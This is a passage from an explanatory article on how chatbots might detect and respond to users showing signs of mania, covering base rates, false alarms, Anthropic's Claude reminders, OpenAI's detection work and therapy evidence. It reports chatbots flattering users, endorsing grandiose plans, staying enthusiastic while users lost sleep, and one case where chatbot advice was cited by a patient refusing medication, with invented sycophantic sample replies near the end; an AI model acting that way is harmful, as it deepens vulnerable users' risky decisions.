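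Neither man's claims have been established. OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits on 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Families suing in San Francisco are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible, as KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes.

### How many users would be manic anyway?

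OpenAI's data cover far more people than any hospital's records do. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports 800 million weekly users, so that estimate corresponds to 560,000 people.

The estimate comes from automated analysis of conversations, not from diagnoses. When a condition is this rare, a small error rate has a large effect. If the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of healthy users, it would add about 400,000 people, which is most of the total. The system could also miss many ill people, such as a manic user who asks only for help with a spreadsheet.

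To judge whether 560,000 is surprisingly high, we can estimate how many users would be manic in a given week if chatbots had no effect. Let U be the number of weekly users, p the share with bipolar I disorder, and w the average number of weeks a year that each of them spends manic. Then

number manic in a given week = U × p × w/52

If 1% of 800 million users have bipolar I and each is manic for six weeks a year, the result is

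800,000,000 × 0.01 × 6/52 ≈ 920,000

This is well above OpenAI's figure. However, 1% is the top of the 0.6–1% range for the share of people who ever have bipolar I, and six weeks is only an assumption. The table shows how the result changes with both numbers. The 0.5% row uses the World Health Organization's estimate for all types of bipolar disorder as a cautious lower value.

| Share of users with the disorder | 2 weeks manic a year | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
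|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 150,000 | 310,000 | 460,000 |
| 0.6% | 180,000 | 370,000 | 550,000 |
| 1% | 310,000 | 620,000 | 920,000 |

The true average could be lower still, because many people with the disorder go a whole year without a manic episode. If 400,000 ChatGPT users become manic each year, as roughly estimated earlier, and each episode lasts eight weeks, about 62,000 are manic in any given week. But OpenAI's figure also includes people with schizophrenia and other forms of psychosis, whom this calculation leaves out.

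Depending on the assumptions, the expected number of manic users could be far below or far above OpenAI's figure of 560,000. The count alone can't show whether all of these users would have become ill without a chatbot, or whether chatbots made some of them ill or worsened their symptoms. Even a count well above the expected number would be hard to interpret, because people whose mood is rising may use ChatGPT more and so be more likely to appear in the data.

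Changes over time would be more informative than a single total. OpenAI could apply the same detection method before and after making a model less flattering, or compare users who received the new model early with similar users who received it later. If chatbots contribute to mania, signs of it should become less common among people using the less flattering model. OpenAI would need to look at what users wrote about their sleep, spending and plans, because the new model might give people fewer openings to express grandiose ideas without reducing mania.

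## Can a chatbot tell mania from ordinary excitement?

A chatbot can pick up some early warning signs of mania from what a user writes, but one excited message is not enough to tell mania from ordinary excitement. Several signs over several days are much stronger evidence of mania, especially if the user sleeps little, isn't tired and suddenly has a huge plan. Even then, the chatbot lacks most of the information a psychiatrist or relative would use.

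### What patients notice first

Andrade-González, Álvarez-Cadenas and colleagues (2020), in *Initial and relapse prodromes in adult patients with episodes of bipolar disorder*, reviewed 22 studies of 1,809 adults. Among the most common early signs of a relapse, seven came only before manic or hypomanic episodes and never before depression:

- talking more than usual
- more energy or goal-directed behaviour
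- racing thoughts
- higher self-esteem
- a stronger interest in sex
- more activity
- spending too much

In most of the studies that measured timing, the signs began one to four weeks before the episode, which would leave time to act.

How often patients report a sign depends on how researchers ask. In one of the reviewed studies, Goossens and colleagues asked open questions, and only 17% of patients mentioned needing less sleep, far below the 77% median for disturbed sleep given earlier. With a checklist, people recall signs they would otherwise forget, but they may also tick too many. The percentages below come from Goossens's study and are more useful for comparing signs than as exact rates. The chat examples are invented.

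| Early sign | Patients who mentioned it | How it might appear in a chat |
|---|---|---|
| More energy | 21% | Four new projects since Monday |
| Less need for sleep | 17% | "Three hours again and I feel amazing" |
| More social contact | 16% | Drafts of messages to people the user hasn't spoken to in years |
| Racing thoughts, anxiety and similar | 9% | Longer, faster messages that jump between subjects |
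| Poor impulse control | 4% | Questions about large purchases, to be made tonight |

Irritability is another sign to consider. In another reviewed study, patients and relatives named hostility and arguing among the most frequent signs. In a chat, these might appear as anger when the chatbot questions a plan, so a chatbot that agrees with everything will rarely provoke it.

First episodes are harder to recognise. In *Clinical characteristic of prodromal symptoms between bipolar I and II disorder*, a study of Chinese patients, about 80% recalled early signs before their first manic or hypomanic episode. But Andrade-González and colleagues found that early signs of a first episode, such as mood swings, often also preceded depression.

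Nearly three-quarters of the reviewed studies relied on memory, and 91% had no comparison group. *Prodrome or risk syndrome* points out that doctors can fully describe the run-up to an illness only once the illness has begun. If someone has an energetic fortnight and then returns to normal, the reviewed studies never count it. They therefore show how often the signs come before mania, but not how often they occur without mania following, and a chatbot would need both figures to tell mania from ordinary excitement.

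### What a chatbot can't see

Many of the earliest signs are physical. Barilla’, Venco and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-Early Warning Signs of Mania in Participants of Bipolar Disorder Psychoeducation Groups*, asked 25 patients in Mantua, Italy, for the first small change they notice before becoming "too high". The patients named 73 signs, most often in appearance and self-care (23%), followed by sleep (17%), activity (16%), hobbies and media use (14%) and risk-taking (11%). Common examples were taking more care over one's looks, waking slightly earlier, exercising more and driving faster. A chatbot would learn of these changes only if the user mentioned them, and few people mention something like driving faster. Posting more often on social media was also common, so some people might message a chatbot more often too.

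Relatives and patients notice different early signs of mania. In a study by Keitner and colleagues, which Andrade-González's team also reviewed, 47% of relatives reported changes in behaviour before mania, compared with 22% of patients. Patients more often reported changes in their thinking (35%, compared with 18% of relatives). A chatbot gets only the patient's account, which may include the racing thoughts but leave out the behaviour that worries the family.

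The chatbot also needs information about what is normal for the user. The psychiatrist Karthik Sarma told López González about a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. Other patients have reported listening to loud music or becoming more religious. None of these would suggest mania to someone who didn't know the patient. Large ambitions tend to persist between episodes, so a recent increase in the number of projects is more informative than how ambitious they are.

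Stored memories of earlier chats could help a chatbot establish a person's baseline, but if the person starts using it in the week their mood begins to rise, it will treat their elevated state as normal.

Even the time of day can be unclear to a chatbot. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude often told people to rest at the wrong time, including at 8:30 in the morning. An employee of Anthropic, Claude's developer, called this "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix. One outside expert suggested that the model was repeating phrases from its training data. If so, the advice didn't show that it had recognised a lack of sleep. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company gives Claude the current date at the start of each conversation, but the date alone doesn't show how long the user has been awake or whether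 they slept between two messages.

### People who can look manic in text

Many healthy people write at night, sleep badly or have big plans. The table applies the diagnostic criteria for mania to five kinds of user. It has not been tested on real chats.

| User | What could look like mania | What would make mania less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Founder near a launch | Short nights, bold claims and dozens of requests a day | The plan is months old, and the founder is exhausted |
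| New parent | Messages at 3 a.m. after very little sleep | The parent longs to sleep and feels worse without it |
| Shift worker | Activity all night | The worker sleeps during the day, on a steady pattern |
| Fiction writer | A narrator chosen to save the world | The writer discusses the narrator as a character |
| Person with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | Abrupt changes of subject, unfinished projects and impulsive purchases | The person has been like this for years |

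Tiredness is probably the most useful clue because it separates ordinary sleep loss from a reduced need for sleep. A chatbot could therefore learn more by asking how the user feels during the day than by checking when the messages were sent, but the answer is less helpful if the user drinks a lot of coffee or takes a stimulant.

An ordinary explanation for lost sleep doesn't rule out mania. A newborn can keep a mother with bipolar disorder awake in the weeks when her risk of postpartum psychosis is highest. A founder prone to mania may be losing sleep just before reaching a major goal. A person can also have both ADHD and bipolar disorder. A chatbot that stops looking for signs of mania once it finds an innocent explanation would miss some of the people most at risk.

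### Why most alarms would be false

Because mania is rare among users at any given moment, even an accurate detector would mostly flag people who don't have it. Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of affected people it flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected people it correctly leaves alone. If p is the chance that a user is affected before the detector runs, then

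share of alarms that are right = (p × sensitivity) / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose that share of users is actually affected, and that a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity (illustrative figures). Among a million users, it would correctly flag 630 of the 700 who are affected and wrongly flag 9,993 of the other 999,300. Only about 6% of its flags would be correct. With 800 million weekly users, it would wrongly flag about 8 million people every week.

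Now suppose that 10% of users who report several nights of little sleep and a sudden huge plan are manic. Among 1,000 such users, the detector flags 90 of the 100 who are manic and 9 of the 900 who aren't. About 91% of its alarms are now correct, although its error rates haven't changed.

The result also depends heavily on specificity, as the table shows for a detector with 90% sensitivity.

| Chance before the alarm | Alarms that are right at 95% specificity | At 99% | At 99.9% |
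|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 1% | 6% | 39% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |

The 10% figure is a strong assumption. To raise the chance from 0.07% to 10%, the reported signs would have to be about 160 times as common in affected users as in others. One sign that was 20 times as common and another that was eight times as common would be enough, but only if the two occurred independently among both affected and unaffected users. In founders, the short nights and the huge plan often occur together because the same launch produces both. The 91% figure also assumes that the detector adds new evidence. If the detector relies on the same remarks about sleep that raised the chance to 10%, the calculation counts those remarks twice and 91% is too high.

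Combining signs over time is much better than reacting to one. A big idea on Tuesday is weak evidence of mania, but the evidence is much stronger if the user also reports three short nights without tiredness by Thursday and is angry by Friday with everyone who advises waiting.

How sure a chatbot needs to be depends on what it does next. If a response brings a benefit B to someone who is affected and has a cost C for someone who isn't, it is worthwhile on average when

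chance of being right × B > chance of being wrong × C

At 6% certainty that a user is manic, a precaution is justified if its benefit to a manic user is about 16 times its harm to a healthy one. At 91% certainty, the benefit need only be one-tenth as large as the harm. Leaving out superlatives does a healthy user almost no harm, so weak evidence can justify it. Telling a healthy founder that they may be ill, or locking them out the night before a launch, does much more harm and needs stronger evidence.

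### Detection in practice

OpenAI describes the same difficulty in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company says it accepts some false alarms because a stricter system would miss too many real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, and that its estimates may "change materially" as its methods improve.

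Single messages are even harder to classify. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the detector in the example classified messages one at a time with the same accuracy, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

OpenAI has since started to combine signs across conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In internal tests with signs spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The system wasn't built for mania and could work less well for it, because early mania may look like a run of good days, whereas suicidal intent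 can be explicit in a single sentence.

Mania might be easier to detect from sensors than from text. Johnson and colleagues cite research from 1982 in which physical activity was an excellent signal of an approaching switch into mania, and argue that changes in activity may be more reliable than changes in mood. Andrade-González and colleagues describe systems that infer mood from people's internet activity and from sensors in phones and clothes. They propose an app that would combine a movement sensor, location data and call records with the patient's own reports. Such systems could still give false alarms, since wrist monitors picked up similar sleep changes when people were well. A chatbot also can't access sensor data unless the user connects a device.

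Research on chat logs is at an earlier stage. In the San Francisco project mentioned earlier, Sarma's group and colleagues at Stanford plan to compare patients' logs with their treatment records to find markers that predict a crisis. Companies could use such markers to decide when to restrict access, Sarma told López González, but "we need data to establish those decision points." To be useful for mania, the comparison should include healthy people who write a lot at night. Otherwise the researchers might find markers of heavy use instead of illness.

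### The dispute over Claude's reminders

In 2025, Anthropic instead asked the chatbot itself to watch for signs. Its system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives in Anthropic's apps, covered users who might "unknowingly be experiencing" symptoms such as mania or psychosis. Anthropic told Claude to avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved, share its concerns openly "without either sugar coating them or being infantilizing", and, where suitable, suggest talking to a professional or a trusted person. Because Claude could forget its instructions during a long conversation, Anthropic sometimes added a reminder to the end of the user's message.

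The reminder angered some users. Its text, which Fitzgerald quotes in *The Long Conversation Problem*, repeated the instruction about mania and also told Claude not to open with praise and to evaluate users' ideas critically. People could read it in Claude's displayed reasoning. Fitzgerald argues that they felt watched and judged, that some began to doubt their own thinking, and that Claude turned from a collaborator into a critic partway through their work. One user complained that every long conversation ended up being about the reminders.

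Fitzgerald's essay is an opinion piece and contains no data on how many users felt this way. The text it quotes also didn't tell Claude to treat long conversations as a sign of illness. But the complaint has some merit, because the reminder appeared when conversations grew long, whether or not the user showed symptoms. Most people who write to a chatbot for hours are not manic, so telling it to look for mania in all of their conversations is likely to produce many false alarms.

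The reminder also combined two measures that need different levels of evidence. A chatbot can flatter everyone less without deciding who is ill, but it has to assess a particular user before telling them that they may be losing touch with reality. By introducing both measures at once, in the middle of a conversation, Anthropic made ordinary criticism look like part of a psychiatric assessment.

Anthropic later softened the instruction. The prompt dated 24 November 2025, published in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), still required Claude to share concerns about mania but dropped the phrase about sugar-coating. It added that reasonable disagreement with Claude does not count as detachment from reality. This addresses a serious error, in which Claude takes each argument a user makes for an unusual idea as a further sign of illness. Anthropic gave no reason in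 the prompt for the change, so it is unclear whether it was a response to the complaints.

The prompts from autumn 2026 account for more of what a chatbot can't know. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells Claude that it can't verify what users report, should avoid claims about anyone's mental state, and should not name a diagnosis the person hasn't disclosed. It still tells Claude to share concerns about signs of mania, so Claude has to raise the signs without naming the condition.

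Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, also keeps the mania instruction and states that Claude cannot diagnose anyone. It adds that when Claude raises a concern, it should not go back over the conversation or its own earlier behaviour, which could prevent some of the arguments about reminders that users disliked. The reminder is still in use. Some form of it is worth keeping because, as Anthropic notes in a call for research on well-being, the need for caution may become clear only over a long conversation.

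### Objections to being monitored

Fitzgerald's main remedy is to make safety measures invisible. Users would not have to read instructions about their own possible symptoms, but the chatbot would still be checking for those symptoms without their knowledge. Fitzgerald also asks for clear information, consent and the right to opt out, which are hard to combine with invisibility. A person losing insight during mania may also opt out just when monitoring would be most useful.

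Fitzgerald argues that visible monitoring is especially harmful to people with a history of mental illness, but doesn't claim to speak for people with bipolar disorder. Researchers need to properly study what people with bipolar disorder think about being monitored by chatbots. Some likely objections follow from how such a system would work.

The first concerns good moods. If someone has told a chatbot about their diagnosis, it might treat every promotion, new relationship or late night as a possible symptom. Most of that person's good days are still just good days, even though the base-rate argument would seem to justify the suspicion, since a known diagnosis raises the chance of mania. A chatbot that keeps questioning good days could teach the person to hide both the diagnosis and the mood. Sarma says that patients sometimes worry about being judged when they discuss their AI use with a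 doctor, and they may worry about the same thing when telling a chatbot about their illness.

A diagnosis could also make a chatbot take a person less seriously. Because irritability is a symptom of mania, the chatbot might treat a complaint about an unfair manager or a controlling partner as a sign of illness, though the complaint may be accurate. A healthy user with the same complaint would get advice.

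Combining signs over time creates a different risk, because the company has to keep some record of the user's sleep, spending and state of mind. Even a short note that someone "may be manic" could seriously harm the user if an employer, an insurer or an opponent in a custody case obtained it, and the note would often be wrong. OpenAI reduces this risk by limiting how long it keeps safety summaries, though its evaluators scored the summaries lower for factual accuracy (4.34 out of 5) than for relevance (4.93).

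The patients in Mantua also watch for signs of mania, but they choose the signs themselves while they are well, and they know what the signs are for. A chatbot that worked from a list the user had written would intrude less than one that searched every conversation for symptoms, and it would have some information about what that person is usually like. It would not help people who have never had an episode, because they have no list to give it.

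## How should a chatbot reply to an expansive or sleepless user?

When a user seems expansive, a chatbot should stay calm, assess their plans plainly and encourage them to postpone anything they can't undo. If the user is also sleeping very little, it should mention the lost sleep and suggest stopping for the night. This advice comes mainly from treatments for bipolar disorder, and nobody seems to have tested it in chatbots used by people prone to mania.

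### Treatments that slow people down

The GOALS programme is the treatment closest to the problem. Johnson and Fulford designed it to interrupt the goal dysregulation loop before it leads to mania. After a general introduction to bipolar disorder, clients work through four parts. The last column of the table is an inference about chatbots and does not come from the programme.

| Part of the programme | What clients practise | What a chatbot could borrow |
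|---|---|---|
| Calming down after a success | Muscle relaxation, a walk, quiet music or cooking, with daily notes on what works | Suggest a break after good news instead of a next step |
| Weighing the cost of goals | A checklist for spotting goals that are too ambitious or costly, and smaller first steps | Ask what the plan would cost if it failed |
| Checking confidence | Comparing how sure they feel with their past record and with other people's opinions | Ask what evidence supports the forecast |
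| Pacing | One goal at a time, limited hours and protected sleep | Stop proposing new projects |

Two people with bipolar disorder who reviewed an early draft objected that ambition was a core part of who they were. Johnson and Fulford therefore changed the second part so that therapists help clients weigh the downsides of their goals without trying to talk them out of all their ambitions. A chatbot has the same reason to raise the downsides of a plan without challenging the user's wish to do something big.

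Ten people with bipolar I disorder completed the programme, attending 13 weekly sessions on average. All were taking mood stabilisers and none was in an episode. Their average score for manic symptoms fell from 5.2 to 1.9 on a scale that runs to 44, and their ambitions became slightly more modest. But the trial had no control group, the raters knew that everyone had received the treatment, and there was no follow-up after the programme ended. A few clients began with raised scores, which might have fallen without treatment. The five who also rated their own manic symptoms reported no significant change. The trial shows that people with bipolar disorder will accept this kind of help, but it does not show that the help prevents mania.

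The evidence for cutting back on activity at the first signs of an episode is somewhat better. Lam, Wong and Sham (2001), in *Prodromes, coping strategies and course of illness in bipolar affective disorder*, interviewed 40 people with bipolar disorder twice, 18 months apart. Those who said they curbed excessive activity when they noticed early signs of mania were significantly less likely to have a manic episode. According to Johnson and colleagues, people in Lam's research described pursuing fewer goals, doing less and choosing calming activities. However, nobody assigned them to cut back. People with milder early signs or better insight would find this easier, and might have avoided an episode anyway.

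Randomised trials get around that problem, and their results are mixed. *Cognitive Theory and Therapy of Bipolar Disorders* (2007) describes three of them:

| Trial | Participants | Manic relapse with therapy | Manic relapse with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues, 1999 | 69 | 27% | 57% |
| Lam and colleagues, 2003 | Over 100 | 17% | 31% |
| Scott and colleagues, 2006 | Over 250 | No significant difference in relapses of any kind | |

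Perry's team taught people to recognise and manage their own early warning signs. Lam's team combined this with work on longer-term problems, though over two years most of the benefit was in preventing depression. Scott's trial included people who were already ill, misused drugs or had had dozens of episodes. Therapy seemed to help those with fewer than 12 past episodes, but it did worse than usual care for those with more. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Cognitive Therapy (CT) for Bipolar Disorder* rates the research support for mania as modest. Johnson and Fulford add that programmes like Perry's strongly emphasise taking medication, so the drugs may explain much of their success.

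All of this also took place over months, mostly with people who were well when they started. *Cognitive behavioral therapy for bipolar disorder* notes that clinicians do not recommend the therapy during acute mania. *Preventing Manic Thinking*, an information sheet from Australia's Centre for Clinical Interventions, gives readers questions such as "If I were not feeling high, what would I be thinking?", but advises them to practise before their mood rises. A chatbot that attempts a therapy session with an expansive or sleepless user is therefore using the method at the wrong time, and would do better to borrow simple rules.

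### Two nights' sleep and two opinions

HeretoHelp's *Bipolar Disorder Preventing Risky Behaviours* (2017), a Canadian self-help sheet, suggests waiting at least 48 hours, including two nights' sleep, before acting on a risky decision; trying out any new idea on at least two trusted people; and avoiding irreversible decisions. These rules are short enough to fit into a chatbot's reply. HeretoHelp offers them as strategies other people have found helpful and cites no trial of them.

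The rules don't require anyone to agree on whether the user is ill, so a founder who is merely excited can follow them without accepting a label. The sleep rule is essential because someone who spends both nights rewriting the business plan has waited 48 hours without getting the sleep the wait was meant to allow. The delay alone may also be too short. A manic user could come back on the third day just as determined, and the two trusted people would then matter more than the delay.

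A chatbot should not count as one of the two people a user needs to ask for an opinion. Its only information about the user is what they have typed, and a user who has spent all night persuading it may regard its agreement as independent support. If asked for a second opinion, the chatbot can give one and add that the user still needs to ask two people.

Therapists have adapted the second-opinion rule for grandiose patients. According to NJ-ACT, Dr Newman, lead author of a cognitive therapy manual for bipolar disorder, recommends suggesting that such patients consult advisers before doing anything risky, as a president would. A therapist who knows the patient may be able to make this comparison safely. A chatbot that made it would be giving one more affirming reply, so it should recommend consulting advisers without mentioning a president.

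A short calculation shows when it makes sense to suggest waiting. Let p be the chance that a rising mood is behind the plan, s the chance that waiting would then prevent a bad decision, L the loss this avoids and D the cost of the delay, which everyone pays. Suggesting a delay is worthwhile on average when

p × s × L > D

Suppose that resigning too soon would leave a manic user out of work for 130 working days, and that waiting would lose two days of progress on the new company. If the suggestion to wait prevents half of the bad resignations, it is worthwhile when the probability that the user is manic exceeds 2/(0.5 × 130), or about 3%. If it prevents only one in ten, the probability must exceed about 15%. Nobody has measured what share of these resignations a chatbot's advice would prevent. But even 15% is far below the certainty a chatbot would need before telling someone that they might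 be manic.

Sometimes waiting does serious harm. A job offer may really expire at noon, and a person leaving a violent partner should not wait two nights just because the decision is hard to reverse. The chatbot should therefore ask whether there is a deadline and who set it. In elevated moods, users often set the deadline themselves. Aaron Beck, who developed cognitive therapy, included "I will do this now" and "Nothing can go wrong" among the typical thoughts of mania.

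### Why contradiction can fail

Many people have good reasons, from their own experience, to value a high mood. *Positive beliefs about mania held by individuals with bipolar disorder* combines 13 studies of 610 people, who described having more energy and confidence, finding company easier, thinking more clearly and being more creative. Some believed they had achieved things that would otherwise have been impossible. If a chatbot tries to avoid flattering such a person by telling them that their state is simply harmful, it contradicts something they remember well.

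The review can't be used to estimate how common these beliefs are, because it left out people who saw nothing good in mania. It cites an estimate that 25–30% of people with bipolar disorder have mixed feelings about mania. In one of the 13 studies, 73% of 103 people would have removed their bipolar disorder permanently if they could. But one of the review's authors has described a relapse-prevention group in which only one person in ten wanted to stop having mania. The 103 people were asked about the whole illness, including depression, which probably explains much of the difference.

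People may also take in less criticism when their mood is high. A participant in another study said she found negative feedback easy to ignore at such times. Mansell and Lam's experiment on advice, mentioned earlier, also suggests this. Its participants were between episodes, so the effect could be larger in someone who is becoming manic. This is a reason to give the most important advice early and briefly.

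Harsh contradiction might even worsen symptoms, given the link between conflict and manic symptoms described earlier. Johnson and Weinberg also cite a study of children with bipolar disorder in which parents' criticism, as rated by observers, predicted more manic symptoms. A quarrel with a chatbot is much less serious than one with a parent, but it could still agitate the user and would keep them typing.

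Therapists often use motivational interviewing for this problem, a method developed for addiction in which the therapist helps a person find their own reasons to change. In the GOALS programme, it comes before the practical work in each of the four main parts. The therapist and client first look at the client's history to see whether, say, bursts of confidence have been a problem. They then discuss the benefits and drawbacks of those bursts, and start on practical strategies only when the client sees a drawback.

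Good evidence supports motivational interviewing as a treatment for substance use, but little evidence supports it for mania. Everyone in the GOALS trial received it along with the other parts of the treatment, so its separate effect is unknown. An earlier pilot also suggests a limit, since the one client with bipolar II disorder had little motivation to change her highs. Many expansive chatbot users would probably feel the same.

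A chatbot should also be careful about copying the method in full. Asking an elated person to list the advantages of quitting their job is likely to produce a long, persuasive list. It is probably safer to ask one question about the cost, such as how many months their savings would last. If the user says money won't be a problem, the chatbot can calculate the number of months for them.

Asking users about their own state may also help. In The Carlat Report's *Therapy for Bipolar Disorder*, the clinician Dr Malliaris advises therapists to guide patients rather than lecture them. Malliaris also says that noticing and recording one's mood helps during mania, when self-awareness falls, but can worsen depression by encouraging people to dwell on their pain. It is therefore useful to ask, "How much have you slept this week, and do you feel tired?" This gives the chatbot its best clue to the user's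 state and makes the user stop to consider it.

Johnson and colleagues describe a related technique, in which people step back from a positive emotion and consider why they feel it. People with bipolar disorder were able to do this when researchers asked them to. A chatbot could ask the user what they would tell a friend with the same plan and as little sleep. We don't know whether this works at 3 a.m. with someone who enjoys the feeling.

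### What developers ask for

The main developers' rules are consistent with much of this. Anthropic's instructions to Claude, described in the previous section, set sensible limits. But the instruction on mania is mostly about beliefs, and an elated user's most damaging request may be for ordinary help, such as polishing a resignation letter.

In October 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Under the revision, models should respond safely and with empathy to possible signs of delusion or mania, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs, and support users' relationships with other people. OpenAI announced the change together with the GPT-5 update it had developed with clinicians. It estimated that with the update, unsatisfactory replies to users with possible psychosis or mania fell by 65% in everyday use. Clinicians who compared replies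 in difficult conversations of this kind judged 39% fewer to be unsatisfactory from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

The second figure is more trustworthy because people made the judgements, but both figures combine psychosis with mania. A model could improve much on these measures by no longer agreeing with delusions and still encourage a sleepless user whose beliefs are merely optimistic. OpenAI also decided what counted as a good reply. Neither result shows whether users slept more, spent less or avoided an episode.

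Weilnhammer and colleagues tested replacing one worrying reply with a calmer one, and their test is the best evidence that a change of tone can affect what follows. It suggests that a chatbot can still recover after being too enthusiastic for an hour, but the test used simulated users, and real users may react differently.

*Position* proposes that users choose a role for the chatbot in advance. A "concierge" carries out requests, a "collaborator" thinks with the user and a "coach" challenges them. The paper also notes that the right role can change during a conversation. In some reported cases, users said they were losing sleep or were unsure what was happening to them, and the chatbot remained an enthusiastic collaborator. An elated user is unlikely to switch to "coach", so the chatbot would have to become more cautious without being asked. The paper's other principles would make this change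 more acceptable. The chatbot should briefly explain why it disagrees, and the user should be able to overrule it, since heavy-handed guidance can provoke people into doing the opposite.

### Matching the reply to the signs

These sources suggest four levels of response, each adding to the one before it. Stronger measures need stronger evidence because most alarms about mania would be false.

| What the user shows | What the chatbot should do | Source of the advice | Tested in chatbots? |
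|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Praise specific work, and only when the user has earned it | Research on sycophancy | Developers can reduce flattery, but nobody has measured the effect on mania |
| Expansive signs | Stop matching the mood, slow down, assess the plan plainly and suggest postponing irreversible steps | GOALS and cognitive therapy | Only calmer wording, with simulated users |
| Expansive signs and very little sleep | Mention the lost sleep, offer to stop until tomorrow and suggest a trusted person or clinician | Coping studies, self-help rules and a survey of psychiatrists | No |
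| Danger or signs of psychosis | Urge care the same day and support prescribed treatment | Ordinary medical practice | Only the content of replies, not what users then did |

The first level applies to everyone, so the chatbot doesn't have to judge who might be ill. Praise such as "The second paragraph explains the risk clearly" is specific and the user can check it, unlike "You have an extraordinary mind." A chatbot that is fairly restrained from the start also avoids the sudden change of manner that upset some of Claude's users.

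A restrained chatbot should still give earned praise, especially to people with a bipolar diagnosis. *Cognitive behavioural therapy for social anxiety disorder in people with bipolar disorder* describes patients who had learned to distrust any good thought about themselves because their grandiose thoughts had misled them. Some feared that noticing their good qualities would bring on mania. Therapists helped them compare the present with past episodes. One man realised that he was now sleeping eight hours a night and taking effective medication, neither of which had been true when he was manic. If a user with bipolar disorder gets a promotion and is sleeping normally, the chatbot should simply congratulate them.

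At the second level, slowing down means shorter replies and no exclamation marks. The chatbot should deal with one project at a time and stop offering further tasks, in line with the pacing part of GOALS. It can still help someone who wants to launch three companies this week by working with them to estimate the costs of one, which is useful if the plan is sound and fairly harmless if it isn't. Assessing the plan plainly means naming its main strength and its main weakness in the same even tone, without a long list of flaws, because the user would probably argue with the least convincing one.

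At the third level, it is hard to decide when to suggest a doctor. *A Smartphone-Based Self-management Intervention for Individuals With Bipolar Disorder (LiveWell)* reports a survey of psychiatrists who advised on an app for patients. Most wanted the app to tell users to call their psychiatrist after two to three days of several manic symptoms, or after three to four days of one or two early warning signs. In an example agreement from HeretoHelp, a patient allows relatives to call the doctor after three days with no more than four hours' sleep a night. These thresholds are for people with a known diagnosis, and most of the sleepless people a chatbot talks to have none.

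There is less guidance for users without a diagnosis. *The Management of Prodromal Symptoms of Bipolar Disorder* (Del Favero, Montemagni and colleagues, 2021) found no clear and widely shared guidance on treating early symptoms in people who are only at risk. A reasonable approach is to use the same three days but suggest a family doctor, giving unusually little sleep without tiredness as the reason. That reason is accurate whether or not the person turns out to have bipolar disorder. An exhausted new parent needs a different reply, such as help planning who gets up for the next feed.

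When a chatbot suggests stopping for sleep, it should end its reply with a statement and tell the user that they can continue tomorrow. An interesting question would undermine the advice by encouraging the user to keep writing. If the user can't sleep, the chatbot can suggest something dull or calming away from the screen. If they keep writing, it can make its replies shorter.

### Danger, psychosis and medicine

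The fourth level applies when waiting until next week could be dangerous. Signs include talk of suicide or violence, hearing voices, fixed beliefs that lead to risky acts, and driving or looking after a child after several days of almost no sleep. The chatbot should tell the user to get medical help today, and to call emergency services if anyone is in immediate danger. It should also ask whether someone is with them. If they are alone, it can offer to help write a message to a relative.

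Researchers disagree on whether a chatbot should challenge a delusion, as the tests described earlier showed, but the chatbot doesn't need to settle that question in an emergency. If a user who hasn't slept for three nights believes that a foreign government is sending them signals, the chatbot can reply that it has no evidence of this, that the experience sounds frightening or intense, and that the lack of sleep is reason enough to see a doctor today. The user can accept that advice while still believing in the signals.

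The strictest rule should be that a chatbot never advises anyone to refuse, stop or reduce a prescribed medicine. Shah and Morrin's patient cited a chatbot's advice when he refused olanzapine. An older trial shows that conversation can also influence such decisions for the better. In 1984 Cochran randomly assigned 28 people who had been prescribed lithium to six sessions of group therapy or to standard care alone. Three people in the therapy group stopped taking lithium, compared with eight in the other group. The trial was small and the therapists were human, but if talking can help people stay on a medicine, it can probably also influence them to stop.

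Users often have legitimate complaints about their medication. A mood stabiliser may make them feel slow, or they may have read that antidepressants can bring on mania. The chatbot can explain known side effects and help the user write down questions for their prescriber. If the symptoms might be a dangerous reaction, it should send the user to urgent care, where a clinician can decide whether to change the dose.

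### A resignation letter at 3 a.m.

Suppose a user writes at 3 a.m. about a start-up that would fill half-empty delivery vans with parcels from small shops. Last month the user interviewed eleven shopkeepers, and nine complained about late deliveries. The user has slept about three hours a night for the past three nights and feels better than ever. They have written forty pages since midnight. They plan to resign at nine and live on savings, and they want the chatbot to polish their resignation letter. They mention no diagnosis.

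A sycophantic reply might begin, "This is a brilliant plan, and you were born to build it." That praises the user and endorses the plan, although the interviews show only that shops have a problem. "Great founders don't need much sleep!" treats a possible symptom as proof of talent. "I've made your letter bolder" hurries the user toward the step that is hardest to undo, and the bolder letter could offend an employer they may need again. "Shall we write to investors next?" gives the user another goal and a reason to stay awake longer.

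A cold reply might say, "You appear to be having a manic episode. Your plan is unrealistic. I can't help with this. Please contact a mental health professional." The chatbot can't know from one message that the user is manic, and the user may stop reading after the first sentence. The user has done some real research, so calling the plan unrealistic is as poorly supported as calling it brilliant. The refusal gives no reason and doesn't prevent the user from writing a resignation letter alone in five minutes. The advice to contact a professional is sound, but the user will probably ignore it because it follows three rebuffs and comes without an explanation.

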